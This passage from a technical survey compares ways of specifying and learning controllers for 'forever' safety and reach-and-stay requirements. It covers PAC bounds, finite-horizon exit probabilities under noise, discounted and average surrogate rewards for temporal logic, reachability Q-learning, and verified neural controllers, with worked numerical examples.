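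Perez and colleagues use the ε-recurrence time, extended to decision processes by taking its largest value over all controllers whose actions depend only on the current state. They modelled it on the *mixing time* in Kearns and Singh (2002), which measures how soon a controller's average reward approaches its long-run value.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, estimates the transition probabilities from episodes of T steps. A state-action pair counts as known once the algorithm has sampled it k times. Until then, the pair leads straight to success in the estimated model. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best controller for this optimistic model, runs it for one episode and updates the model. This leads the algorithm to explore, since a controller that looks good only because of an unknown pair will soon try that pair. The algorithm stops when every pair that the controller might reach within T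 steps is known.

With N states, K actions and a permitted failure probability δ, the required number of samples per pair is

k = ln(2NK/δ) × N²T² / (2ε²),

rounded up. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final controller's satisfaction probability is then within 6ε of the highest possible. Perez and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the controllers used during learning are worse than 9ε-optimal for a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, this number grows in proportion to N³KT³/ε⁴.

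This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which applies only when the number of samples does not depend on T. In the mirrored processes, T grows in proportion to 1/p, so the bound grows as p shrinks.

The experiments suggest that the bound is far from tight. In one, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells while avoiding a trap. The system and its automaton together had 12 states, 4 actions and a recurrence time of 19 for ε = 0.05. For δ = 0.1, the formula requires k to be about 71 million samples for each state-action pair, and the program took about 40 minutes. This guarantees only a satisfaction probability within 0.3 of the best, but every controller that Perez and colleagues saw the program produce with this k was optimal. In a second experiment, on a chain of eight states, a much smaller k was typically enough.

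A user who knows only p_min and the number of states can calculate an upper bound on T, but it may be enormous. For the grid, where the smallest transition probability is 0.2, the formula gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19. Since k grows with the square of T, that bound would make the algorithm useless even for this small problem.

More recent work has reduced the cost for some objectives. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study tasks in which the system must visit a target region infinitely often, with further probabilistic constraints such as safety requirements. Their algorithm can sample any action in any state. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs a number of samples per state-action pair proportional to

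1/p + B/ε²,

where p is a lower bound on certain nonzero transition probabilities and B limits how long the system spends in states that it will eventually leave for good. The mirrored processes show that the 1/p term is hard to avoid, since reaching their goal also means visiting it infinitely often.

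## The view that the requirement should cover a finite period

There may be no controller that can keep a system in the safe set forever. More data and better algorithms do not help then, so many control engineers replace "forever" with a stated duration.

### Permanent invariance under Gaussian noise

Suppose the state is a single number x, the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, and

xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + uₖ + wₖ,

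where uₖ is the controller's input and wₖ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, drawn afresh at each step. The system is stable. Without noise or inputs, the state halves at each step, so a run that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

With noise, the next state is a Gaussian variable with mean 0.5xₖ + uₖ. The safest input is uₖ = −0.5xₖ, which puts the mean at 0, in the middle of the safe set. The state then leaves the set only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations in either direction, which has a probability of about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. Any other input makes an exit more likely, so the probability of staying safe for n steps is at most (1 − 5.7 × 10⁻⁷)ⁿ under any controller. This bound approaches zero as n grows, so the satisfaction probability is 0 for every controller. If the goal set is the same interval, it is also 0 for both forms of reach-and-stay, because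 the state would have to stay in the interval for infinitely many steps after its last entry.

In *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, Tkachev and Abate (2012) proved a general version of this result for a fixed closed loop. They call a set of states *absorbing* if a process that starts anywhere in the set is still in it at the next step with probability 1. They assume that the safe set is closed and bounded, and that a small change in the state has only a small effect on the distribution of the next state. Permanent invariance then has probability zero from every starting state exactly when the safe set has no nonempty absorbing subset.

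The proof starts with the whole safe set and keeps only the states from which the next state is safe with probability 1. Each later round keeps only the states from which the next state is, with probability 1, among those left by the previous round. Any states that remain after every round form the largest absorbing subset. If there are none, the set is empty after some number m of rounds, so the system can leave within m steps from every safe state. The probability of staying for m steps is then at most some ρ < 1, and the probability of staying for many such periods in a row shrinks towards zero. In the Gaussian example, the first round removes every state, because the noise can carry the system out from anywhere.

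A satisfaction probability of 0 does not help an engineer tell good controllers from bad ones. The table compares the safest controller with one that always chooses uₖ = 0, for runs that start at 0.

| Probability of staying safe for | Input always 0 | Safest input |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.985 | 0.9994 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 steps | less than 0.000001 | 0.56 |
| forever | 0 | 0 |

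At 50 steps a second, an eight-hour shift has 1.44 million steps, and even the safest controller fails in about 56 per cent of shifts. If the engineer uses better hardware to reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 0.2 to 0.15, that controller fails in fewer than one shift in 26,000, but its probability of staying safe forever is still 0, as in the last row.

Control researchers often instead use the *K-step exit probability*, the probability that the state leaves the safe set within K steps. *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety* (2023) adopts it because a system with unbounded disturbances will almost surely leave any closed and bounded region eventually. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) gives a similar reason for Gaussian noise. In *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic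 Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026), the task is to stay as close as possible to a given sequence of inputs while keeping the system safe throughout a finite horizon with probability at least 1 − ε.

### Bounded noise and absorbing safe sets

Defenders of the infinite requirement can reply that real disturbances have limits. A gust of wind has a maximum speed and a motor has a maximum force. Suppose the noise in the example never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. Then, even with no input, a state between −1 and 1 moves to a state of magnitude at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1, so the whole safe set is absorbing and every run that starts in it stays in it forever.

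This reply requires a known bound on the disturbances. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) objects that known bounds are uncommon in practice and make controllers overly cautious. It adds that unbounded disturbances arise naturally when a robot estimates its state from noisy measurements, for example with a Kalman filter.

The answer can also depend on events too rare to measure. If the Gaussian noise in the example never exceeds five standard deviations, the safest controller stays safe forever with probability 1 instead of 0. The two kinds of noise differ on about one step in 1.74 million, so a tester who records a million steps will probably see no difference. Over 1,000 steps, the change only raises the probability of staying safe from 0.9994 to 1. As with the sealed and leaky chains, an arbitrarily small chance of leaving at each step reduces the satisfaction probability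 to zero. Tkachev and Abate therefore warn that a negligible change to a model estimated only from measurements can always remove its absorbing subsets.

Some systems have absorbing safe states for reasons that do not depend on a noise bound. A docked robot can switch off its motors, and a parked car stays parked. According to *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023), if the safe set of a system with control inputs contains a region that the system never leaves, the infinite-horizon safety probability is the probability of reaching that region while remaining safe. If there is no such region, the probability is zero. The robot's infinite-horizon safety probability is therefore its probability of reaching the dock safely, which can vary greatly between controllers.

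Unbounded noise does not always rule out permanent safety. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) points out that the probability of ever leaving is the sum, over all steps, of the probability of leaving for the first time at that step. This sum can stay below a chosen ε if the terms shrink fast enough. One such case is a system whose noise fades as the state approaches 0, a type that Tkachev and Abate analyse. Suppose

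xₖ₊₁ = (0.5 + 0.5ξₖ)xₖ,

where ξₖ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected square of the state halves at each step, and from this their method gives a probability of at least 0.99 that a run starting at 0.1 stays between −1 and 1 forever. The runs approach the absorbing state 0 but never reach it. (Laurenti and Lahijanian's two cases exclude this system by a continuity assumption.)

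The argument for a finite period is strongest when the noise is persistent and has either no bound or an unknown one. If the system has a safe state in which it can remain, the requirement can cover all future time, and limiting it to a finite period is optional.

### Finite versions of the two specifications

Invariance becomes "safe for H steps", which requires every state from s₀ to s_H to be in the safe set. Reach-and-stay needs two numbers, a deadline T for reaching the goal set and a duration D for staying there. The two forms of reach-and-stay still differ when the period is finite.

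| Requirement | An episode passes if | Longest episode needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for H steps | every state from step 0 to step H is safe | H steps |
| Reach within T and stay for D, first-entry form | the state first enters the goal set at some step k ≤ T and is there at every step from k to k + D | T + D steps |
| Reach within T and stay for D, eventual form | for some k ≤ T, the state is in the goal set at every step from k to k + D | T + D steps |

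The run in the earlier example enters the goal set at step 2, leaves at step 4 and returns for good at step 5. If T is 5 and D is 3, the run fails the first-entry form at step 4. It passes the eventual form at step 8, when it has stayed in the goal set for three steps after returning.

Many episodes can stop early, but the horizon has to allow for the latest permitted arrival. With T = 400 and D = 600, a pendulum that first reaches the top at step 400 must balance until step 1,000. If the episode ended at step 999, the result would still be undecided. Finite-trace logic would give a verdict anyway, but for a shorter stay than the requirement specifies.

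Every requirement in the table is finitary, so with these horizons the pass probability equals the satisfaction probability. A tester can estimate it directly from independent episodes that start as the system will start in use. If 3 of 1,000 such episodes fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.77 per cent, the value at which three or fewer failures would occur only 5 per cent of the time. The tester can then claim with 95 per cent confidence that the controller meets the requirement with probability at least 0.992. To claim at least 0.999 with the same confidence, the tester needs 2,995 episodes without a failure, in line with the rule of three.

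The number of steps to test grows with the required duration. If the system must stay safe for an eight-hour shift at 50 steps a second, those 2,995 episodes contain about 4.3 billion steps.

### Training for the probability itself

A learning algorithm can also optimise directly for the finite requirement. In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) study *reach-avoid* problems, in which the system must reach a target set within a fixed time without first entering a set it must avoid. Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so they construct rewards whose expected sum equals the probability of success.

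They add the remaining time to the state, which counts down at each step. If the system enters the target set or the avoid set, it stays where it is until time runs out. The reward is 1 at the end if the state is in the target set, and 0 otherwise. As with the earlier pass-or-fail reward, the expected total is the probability of success. Since an episode has at most one nonzero reward, the algorithm can add up the rewards without discounting later ones.

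For invariance, the system can get trapped only in the avoid set, which contains all unsafe states. The controller keeps acting while the state is safe and receives the reward if the state is still safe at the end. Adding the remaining time to the state matters because the same position can be promising with ten seconds left and hopeless with one. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove a related result for safety over H steps. Under their assumptions, a deterministic controller that uses only the current state and step number can achieve the highest possible safety probability.

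The expected reward exactly equals the success probability, but a neural network only approximates it. To improve the approximation, Hoshino and Nakahira use a partial differential equation that links the probabilities at neighbouring states and times. Training relies mainly on simulated runs at first, then gradually gives more weight to a penalty for violating this equation. They apply the method to a one-dimensional problem with a known solution and to a drifting car whose state, including the remaining time, has eight dimensions. They also prove that if the learned function is smooth enough and nearly satisfies the equation and its boundary conditions, it is close to the learned controller's success probability, up to a small smoothing of the target set. Unlike learning from the reward alone, checking the partial differential equation requires the equations of the system.

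Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, use a richer reward that measures how well an episode meets its requirement. They write the requirement as a tree whose leaves are formulas of *signal temporal logic*, a logic for measured quantities such as distance and speed, which can attach time limits to "always" and "eventually". Each finite episode receives a score U that combines the margin by which it meets the requirement with penalties for unsafe states. U is never positive when the episode violates the requirement. If U* is the highest possible score, then

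probability of satisfaction ≥ (expected U) / U*.

Each violating episode adds zero or less to the average score, and each satisfying episode adds at most U*. So if U* is 1 and the expected score is 0.8, at least 80 per cent of episodes satisfy the requirement. A tester who estimates the expected score from a sample must also allow for sampling error.

But the controller with the highest expected score may not have the highest probability of success. Suppose one controller scores 1 in 90 per cent of episodes and just violates the requirement in the rest, with a score near 0. A second controller always satisfies the requirement with a score of 0.5. Training selects the first because its average score is higher, at about 0.9. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge this problem for systems with random transitions. They prove that, if transitions are deterministic and the set of actions is finite,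 a controller with the highest expected reward satisfies the requirement with probability 1, provided that a positive score is possible from almost every starting state.

### Controllers verified for K steps

Sampling can miss rare failures even within the chosen period. Given the system's dynamics, a verifier can instead check all starting states at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains the method for a neural-network controller. The verifier starts with a region of states and computes a simple region, such as a box, that contains every possible next state and possibly others. It then repeats the step from the new region. If none of the first K computed regions touches the unsafe set, every run from the starting region is safe for K steps.

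The boxes also contain states that the system cannot reach, and this excess tends to grow with each step, so a safe controller may fail the check. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) therefore train controllers to be easy to verify. They start with one step and gradually increase the number, adding a penalty when a computed box overlaps the unsafe set. They also store regions that came close to being unsafe, so that later training does not undo earlier progress. If one controller does not work for all starting states, they train others for the remaining regions.

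Their systems are deterministic, with dynamics given by a known neural network. The table compares their results with the best of six other training methods.

| Task | Steps verified for all starting states | Best other method | Controllers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| Driving around moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 2 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 4 |
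| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 2 |

For a drone in three dimensions, they verified 15 steps, while the best other method verified 4. Safety greatly reduced the reward only in lane following, where they averaged 214 and the best other method scored 383.

The team also simulated full 500-step episodes from 10 million sampled starting states in each task and saw no unsafe state. By the rule of three, this gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the probability of failure within 500 steps. Safety is therefore proved for the model over the first 15 to 80 steps, but supported only by statistical evidence for the rest.

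In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) use only sampling, so their method works even when the system is a black box. Their robot must drive to a goal and, whenever it risks a collision within a second, turn away in a prescribed direction. They express this rule in signal temporal logic as an "always" formula, but their trajectories last at most 300 steps, or about 10 seconds.

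They begin with a hand-written safe controller and test it with small random changes to its inputs. They then use reinforcement learning to choose changes within the same range that reach the goal faster, and finally test the learned controller. Each trajectory scores −1 if it breaks the rule, and otherwise gets a score for progress and speed. In 50 trajectories of the learned controller, the lowest score was 0.221, so none broke the rule.

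The lowest of N scores supports the claim, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, that a new trajectory under the same test conditions will score at least as high with probability 1 − ε or more. For N = 50 and ε = 0.05, the confidence is 92.3 per cent. Nine more trajectories would have raised it above 95 per cent, provided the lowest score was still positive.

### What happens after the last required step

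A requirement that covers H steps does not restrict what happens after step H. This is harmless if the system stops or resets at step H, but most controllers run longer than their training episodes. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, one of the other methods kept the two-dimensional drone clear of fixed obstacles for 50 steps in 99.9 per cent of cases, but for 500 steps in only 84.5 per cent. They concede that verification for K steps gives a clearly weaker guarantee than invariance, though they consider it more practical.

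Training for a finite period can also lead a controller into states from which it can no longer avoid failure. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres a second towards a wall 110 metres away and can slow down by at most 5 metres a second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. In a five-second episode it can drive 100 metres at full speed and pass the test 10 metres from the wall, although a collision became unavoidable after 3.5 seconds. If the reward also increases with distance, training will reinforce this behaviour over braking in time. That controller would fail a six-second episode, but a car trained for six seconds could drive at 18 metres a second and end 2 metres from the wall, again too fast to stop.

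Wu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they increased the number of verified steps one at a time. A controller trained for k steps could leave the system close to the unsafe region and moving towards it, which made verification for k + 1 steps fail. They therefore trained and verified several steps ahead, which moves the problem to a later step.

A condition on the final state can remove it. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) establishes safety over an infinite horizon from a finite-horizon check, using a backup controller and a set in which the system can remain with a chosen probability. For the car, it would be enough to require that every episode end with the car at rest or far enough from the wall to stop, as long as a backup controller then applies the brakes.

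## The view that rewards can approach the infinite requirement

An engineer can keep "forever" in the requirement and train a controller on a *surrogate reward*, a numerical stand-in for the specification. As a parameter in the reward approaches its limit, the controller with the highest expected reward becomes the one most likely to satisfy the specification.

### Discounting as random termination

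The usual parameter is the *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1. A reward at step t counts γᵗ times its face value, so a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The expected discounted total of rewards equals the expected undiscounted total when the run stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. Such a run reaches step t with probability γᵗ, which is the weight that discounting gives to that step. It lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999.

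For invariance, let each safe step earn a reward of 1 − γ until the state first leaves the safe set. A run that stays safe forever has a total discounted reward of 1. A run that becomes unsafe at step n has a total of 1 − γⁿ, which is the probability that the random stop comes before the failure. Discounting replaces the fixed horizon N with a random one and gives every step some weight, though very little to late steps.

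Suppose controller A never fails in 90 per cent of runs and fails at once in the rest, while controller B always fails at step 1,000. Their satisfaction probabilities are 0.9 and 0.

| Discount factor | Value of A | Value of B | Training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.9 | 0.99996 | B |
| 0.9999 | about 0.9 | 0.095 | A |

The ranking reverses at γ ≈ 0.9977. If B failed at step 1,000,000 instead, the ranking would not reverse until γ ≈ 0.9999977. For any finite system, a γ close enough to 1 ranks the controllers correctly, but how close depends on the failure times, which are not available to the learner.

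For reachability, discounting penalises controllers that succeed late. In the earlier example of gambling and waiting, suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, gambling has a value of 0.495 and waiting only 0.089, although waiting succeeds with probability 1. Waiting scores higher only if γ exceeds 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.999. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a result by Alur, Bansal and colleagues that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards preserves the best controller in every system when the transition probabilities are unknown.

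### A reward for every formula

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, construct a surrogate reward for any linear temporal logic formula and any finite system. The learner does not need to know the transition probabilities, or even which of them are zero.

They first translate the formula into an automaton. Some of its states are *accepting*, and a run satisfies the formula if the automaton can visit accepting states infinitely often. Small automata are enough for the specifications in this report.

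| Specification | The automaton is in an accepting state while | It enters a trap when |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | every state so far has been safe | the state leaves the safe set |
| Reach-and-stay, first-entry form | the state has entered the goal set and not left | the state leaves the goal set |
| Reach-and-stay, eventual form | the controller has committed and the state has stayed in the goal set since | the state is outside the goal set after the commitment |

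No prefix shows that the state has left the goal set for the last time, so the automaton for the eventual form lets the controller choose when to jump. The jump amounts to a guess that the state will stay in the goal set from then on. The controller cannot undo a wrong guess within an episode, but it can guess differently in the next.

The system and the automaton form a *product process*, whose states are pairs of a system state and an automaton state. The jump becomes an extra action. An optimal controller for the product process needs only the current pair to choose an action. In the original system, this controller has finite memory.

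The reward uses two discount factors, γ and γ_B. An accepting pair gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. Any other pair gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ. Equivalently, the run ends in success with probability 1 − γ_B at each accepting pair and in failure with probability 1 − γ at each other pair. The expected total reward is the probability of ending in success. Both factors approach 1, but γ must approach it faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to zero.

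To see why one factor is not enough, consider a run that visits an accepting pair once every 100 steps forever. It satisfies the formula, so its value should be close to 1. With a single factor, its value just after arriving at an accepting pair approaches 0.01 as the factor approaches 1, because the reward then measures how often the visits occur. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the value is

(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γ⁹⁹) ≈ 0.91,

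and it approaches 1 in the limit.

### The limit theorem and its threshold

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, for every fixed controller in the product process, the value of each state approaches the satisfaction probability from that state as γ approaches 1. The proof uses the fact that a run of a finite Markov chain reaches a bottom component with probability 1.

If the component contains an accepting pair, the run keeps returning to that pair. The expected time between returns is finite, so the calculation above applies with that time in place of 100, and the value approaches 1. The steps before the run reaches the component reduce the value by a factor that also approaches 1. If the component contains no accepting pair, the run can earn rewards only before entering it. Those rewards total at most 1 − γ_B^m on average, where m is the expected number of steps before entry, and this bound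 approaches 0. The controller's value therefore approaches its probability of entering a component with an accepting pair, which is its satisfaction probability.

The product process has only finitely many deterministic controllers that act on the current pair, so there is a smallest positive difference d between their satisfaction probabilities. Once γ is close enough to 1 that every value is within d/2 of the corresponding probability, the controller with the highest value also has the highest satisfaction probability. Training can therefore use a γ below 1, but how close γ must be to 1 depends on d, the return times and m, all of which depend on the unknown system.

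Training uses *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each state and action. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for that state and action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With discount factors below 1, the table converges to a unique solution. With factors of exactly 1, the rewards are 0 and any constant satisfies the equations in a loop, so a table that starts with 1 everywhere may never change.

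In one experiment, a robot on a grid of 20 cells had to reach a cell of one of two kinds and stay there, without ever entering an unsafe cell. It moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps each, the learned controller took a route that succeeds with probability 1 instead of the shortest route, on which the robot would have entered an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. In a second task, a robot had to repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger. This task used episodes of 1,000 steps and a product process with 940 states.

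The grid task combines invariance with the eventual form of reach-and-stay, but the robot could not leave the goal cells, so staying required no skill. For invariance alone, the discount factors in these experiments could be misleading. Every safe step is then an accepting one, so only γ_B, which was 0.99, matters. With that factor, the same method would prefer controller B, which always fails at step 1,000, to controller A.

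### Discounting inside the logic

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, by Alur, Bastani and colleagues, uses discounting to change the requirement. In its logic, a run receives a score from 0 to 1 instead of being judged true or false. "Eventually *p*" with discount factor λ scores λⁿ if *p* first holds at step n, and "always *p*" scores 1 − λⁿ if *p* first fails at step n. The score for "always *safe*" is therefore the discounted reward for invariance, but here it is the objective rather than an approximation to one.

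For F G *goal*, each unbroken stay in the goal set scores λⁿ(1 − λᵐ), where n is the step at which it begins and m is its length, and the run receives the score of its best stay. The two operators may also have different values of λ. With λ = 0.99, a pendulum that is up from step 100 to step 399 and then stays down forever scores about 0.35, while one that reaches the top at step 200 and stays there forever scores about 0.13. Earlier and longer stays score higher, but a run that violates the specification can outscore one that satisfies it. Even a contradiction, such as "*p* always holds, and eventually *p* does not hold", can score almost 0.5 if *p* fails after 69 steps.

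In exchange, a learner can have a PAC guarantee without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. Their example resembles the earlier two-room example. If the hidden chance of failure at each step is small enough, failure will probably come late, so even the wrong action scores highly.

Discounted formulas can also require a controller to have more memory. For ordinary temporal logic, finite memory is always enough. Alur, Bastani and colleagues show that when operators have different discount factors, the best controller may need unlimited memory, for example to count how long the system has waited in its starting state. If all operators share one factor, finite memory is enough again, and an automaton can translate the formula into ordinary discounted rewards.

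### Average rewards

Another option is to drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. The simplest version gives a reward of 1 for each step in the goal set, but this can favour the wrong controller. Suppose one controller balances a pendulum forever in half of its runs and leaves it hanging in the others, while a second keeps the pendulum up 99 per cent of the time but forever lets it fall and swings it back up. The second has the higher average reward, 0.99 against 0.5, but it satisfies F G *up* with probability 0, while the first satisfies it with probability 0.5.

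The automata described above remove this problem for invariance and reach-and-stay. Each step in an accepting state earns a reward of 1, and all other steps earn 0. A run that violates the specification ends in the trap or never reaches an accepting state, so its long-run average reward is 0. A run that satisfies the specification has an average of 1, provided that, for reach-and-stay, the controller commits correctly. The highest expected average therefore equals the highest probability of satisfying the specification, and there is no parameter to tune.

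However, algorithms that learn from average rewards usually need a *communicating* system, in which some controller can get from any state to any other. A trap violates this condition. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) therefore consider only *absolute liveness* specifications, which remain satisfied when any finite prefix is added to a satisfying run. They design the rewards so that the combined system and automaton remain communicating, and prove that learning converges in a single uninterrupted run. They report that the method reliably found optimal controllers on their benchmarks, including where earlier methods failed.

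The eventual form of reach-and-stay is an absolute liveness specification, because a system can leave the goal set and still satisfy it by later returning for good. Invariance and the first-entry form are not absolute liveness specifications, because a single bad prefix can violate them. The method is therefore better suited to systems that can always recover from a failure, such as a pendulum that can swing up again, than to systems that may not recover, such as a robot that can fall down stairs.

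Kazemi and colleagues prefer averages partly because a discount factor γ near 1 makes learning slow. A full round of exact discounted updates may shrink the largest error only by a factor of γ. Reducing that error tenfold can then take about 230 rounds for γ = 0.99 and 230,000 for γ = 0.99999.

### What the learner should do at a time limit

Discounting does not settle what to do when an episode ends at a fixed step N. The learning rule still has to assign a value to the steps that would have followed. Take the earlier controller that drifts from 0 to 0.9 in 1,000 steps and leaves the safe set at step 1,112, and compare it with the one that turns back at 0.9 and stays safe forever. With γ = 0.999, the learner might value the state at the time limit in any of these ways:

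| Treatment of the time limit | Value at 0.9 if the state drifts on | Value at 0.9 if the controller turns back |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 0 |
| Success | 1 | 1 |
| Interruption, with a correct estimate of later rewards | 0.106 | 1 |

If reaching the time limit counts as failure, the learner treats a safe state as worthless merely because the episode ended there. It may then assign different values to the same state at different steps, although the controller does not receive the time as an input. If reaching the limit counts as success, as it does in COSYNNC for invariance, the learner rewards states from which failure is already unavoidable.

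An estimate of later rewards can distinguish the two controllers only if some episodes show what happens beyond 0.9, for example by starting there.

Pardo and colleagues recommend such an estimate when the time limit exists only to make training easier, as it did for their hopping robot. When the task really ends at step N, they instead include the remaining time in the controller's input. Gymnasium has separate flags for termination and truncation, so a learning rule can distinguish the two cases.

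A learner can also avoid fixed limits by stopping each episode with probability 1 − γ after every step. The share of episodes that are still safe when they stop is an unbiased estimate of the discounted value. However, if B fails at step 1,000,000, ranking A above B requires a γ that makes the average episode more than 430,000 steps long.

### Learning reachability in the limit

Palasamudram and colleagues use no rewards. Their reachability algorithm guesses a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities and keeps lowering it, so it does not need one as input.

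In stage k, the guess, the tolerance and the permitted probability of error are all 1/2ᵏ. The algorithm simulates the system, builds a partial model, calculates lower and upper bounds on the best probability of reaching the goal, and outputs a controller. The proof that this eventually works has three steps:

1. From some stage on, the guess is at or below the true minimum, so each later stage has a valid PAC guarantee.
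2. A finite system has finitely many deterministic controllers that use only the current state, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal controller must be optimal.
3. The permitted error probabilities have a finite sum. With probability 1, only finitely many stages therefore output a controller that is not optimal.

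With probability 1, then, every controller after some finite stage is exactly optimal. This is stronger than ordinary convergence, in which the success probability only has to approach the best possible value.

The team tested a program based on this algorithm on nine standard models, with ten trials each. The controller's success probability typically reached its final level in stage 2, but took until stage 7 on the slowest model. The number of samples needed ranged from 55 to about 569 million. On one model, the calculated bounds only began to converge around stage 16, long after the controller had become optimal.

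The proof requires an astronomically large number of simulations, so the program uses far fewer. It also uses a rule of thumb to decide when a simulation is stuck in a loop. The results show that optimal controllers can appear early, but the program does not meet all the conditions of the proof.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove convergence for Quasar, a model-free Q-learning algorithm with no discount factor. Quasar fixes the value of each target state at 1 and of every other final state at 0, and its updates carry these values back to earlier states.

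Quasar requires that no controller can keep the system among the non-final states forever. The expected time to reach a final state then has an upper bound T over all states and controllers, and each round of exact updates multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/T. This bound serves the same purpose as a discount factor, but the user does not have to know it. With suitable step sizes and continued exploration, the estimates converge with probability 1, and the controller that always picks the action with the highest estimate is optimal from some point on.

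A second version, Quasar-BR, performs the updates in reverse order after each episode ends, so that a success can affect the whole path at once. If an episode reaches its time limit, the algorithm uses the estimated value of the last state. Quasar-BR brought the error in the estimated success probability below 0.01 on all nine benchmarks, while the staged algorithm did so on only two within 36 hours.

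The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, partly because it concerns the estimated probability. The staged algorithm may already have found the right controller while its bounds are still wide. On six of the benchmarks the best success probability is 1, and Quasar-BR needed at most 215 samples. Chang and Bansal explain this speed with a theorem that, under their assumption, any controller succeeds with probability 1 in a system where every final state that can occur is a target. The choice of controller therefore doesn't matter in such a system. On a seventh benchmark the correct answer is 0.00002, already within 0.01 of the initial estimate of 0. The remaining two took about 10,000 and 10 million samples.

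### From reachability to staying forever

Both papers present reachability as the basis for all of temporal logic. The highest probability of satisfying any formula equals the highest probability of reaching a state of the product process from which some controller satisfies it with probability 1. For invariance, these states are the ones from which a controller can keep the system safe forever with probability 1, and the system must reach one of them without first becoming unsafe.

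Which states belong to this set depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. But a learner that starts with no knowledge of the system does not know which transitions are possible, so it again faces the problem of the sealed and leaky chains.

Quasar's assumption excludes the behaviour that invariance requires, because a controller that can keep the system safe forever can also keep it among the non-final states forever. To apply Quasar, someone must first find each region in which the system can remain and replace it with a single state. Chang and Bansal did this for the three benchmarks that needed it, using a standard procedure that requires the system's graph. For reach-and-stay, the same applies to regions inside the goal set. Finding such a region is easy for a robot that can switch off its motors in a dock, but it is the main difficulty for a pendulum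 that must keep balancing.

The staged approach can in principle correct mistakes about such regions. If a region has an exit with probability one in a million, early stages may treat it as sealed, but from stage 20 on the guessed minimum is small enough to require a proper search for the exit. But the nine experiments tested only reachability.

### Why convergence gives no stopping time

The staged algorithm changes its controller for the last time at some finite stage, but the learner cannot detect when that stage has passed. A controller that has stayed the same for ten stages may still change in the eleventh, when a rare transition first appears.

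Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap between the best and next-best controllers, which could in theory provide a stopping point. For a system with three states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.001, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁴², so the learner would have to wait until stage 138. However, the actual gap in the mirrored processes with p = 0.001 is 1. Using the bound also requires some prior knowledge of the system, because the user must know the denominators of the transition probabilities.

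No stopping rule can work in every system. If neither button in the mirrored processes ever did anything, a rule that always stops eventually would stop without seeing an exit. If the buttons do work, but rarely enough, the rule will usually still stop before seeing an exit, so the earlier argument about guessing between red and blue applies.

In practice, the staged program stops when another round narrows its bounds by no more than a chosen amount, and Quasar's basic version stops when the largest update in an episode is small. Neither condition shows that the controller is optimal. In their experiments, Chang and Bansal instead stopped Quasar once its table had stayed within 0.001 of the correct values for three successive checks. They could do this because they had already calculated those values from the full models.

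## The view that the property must be proved from a model

One can also use a full model of the closed loop to decide whether a specification holds, without running any episodes. If the model gives every possible next state for each state, one can check a single step from all the states in a set at once, then extend the result to infinitely many steps by induction.

### Induction from a single step

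Suppose the state is a single number x, and one step of the closed loop changes it to

x′ = 0.5x + w,

where the disturbance w can take any value from −0.4 to 0.4 at each step. The safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, and the goal set is the interval from −0.85 to 0.85.

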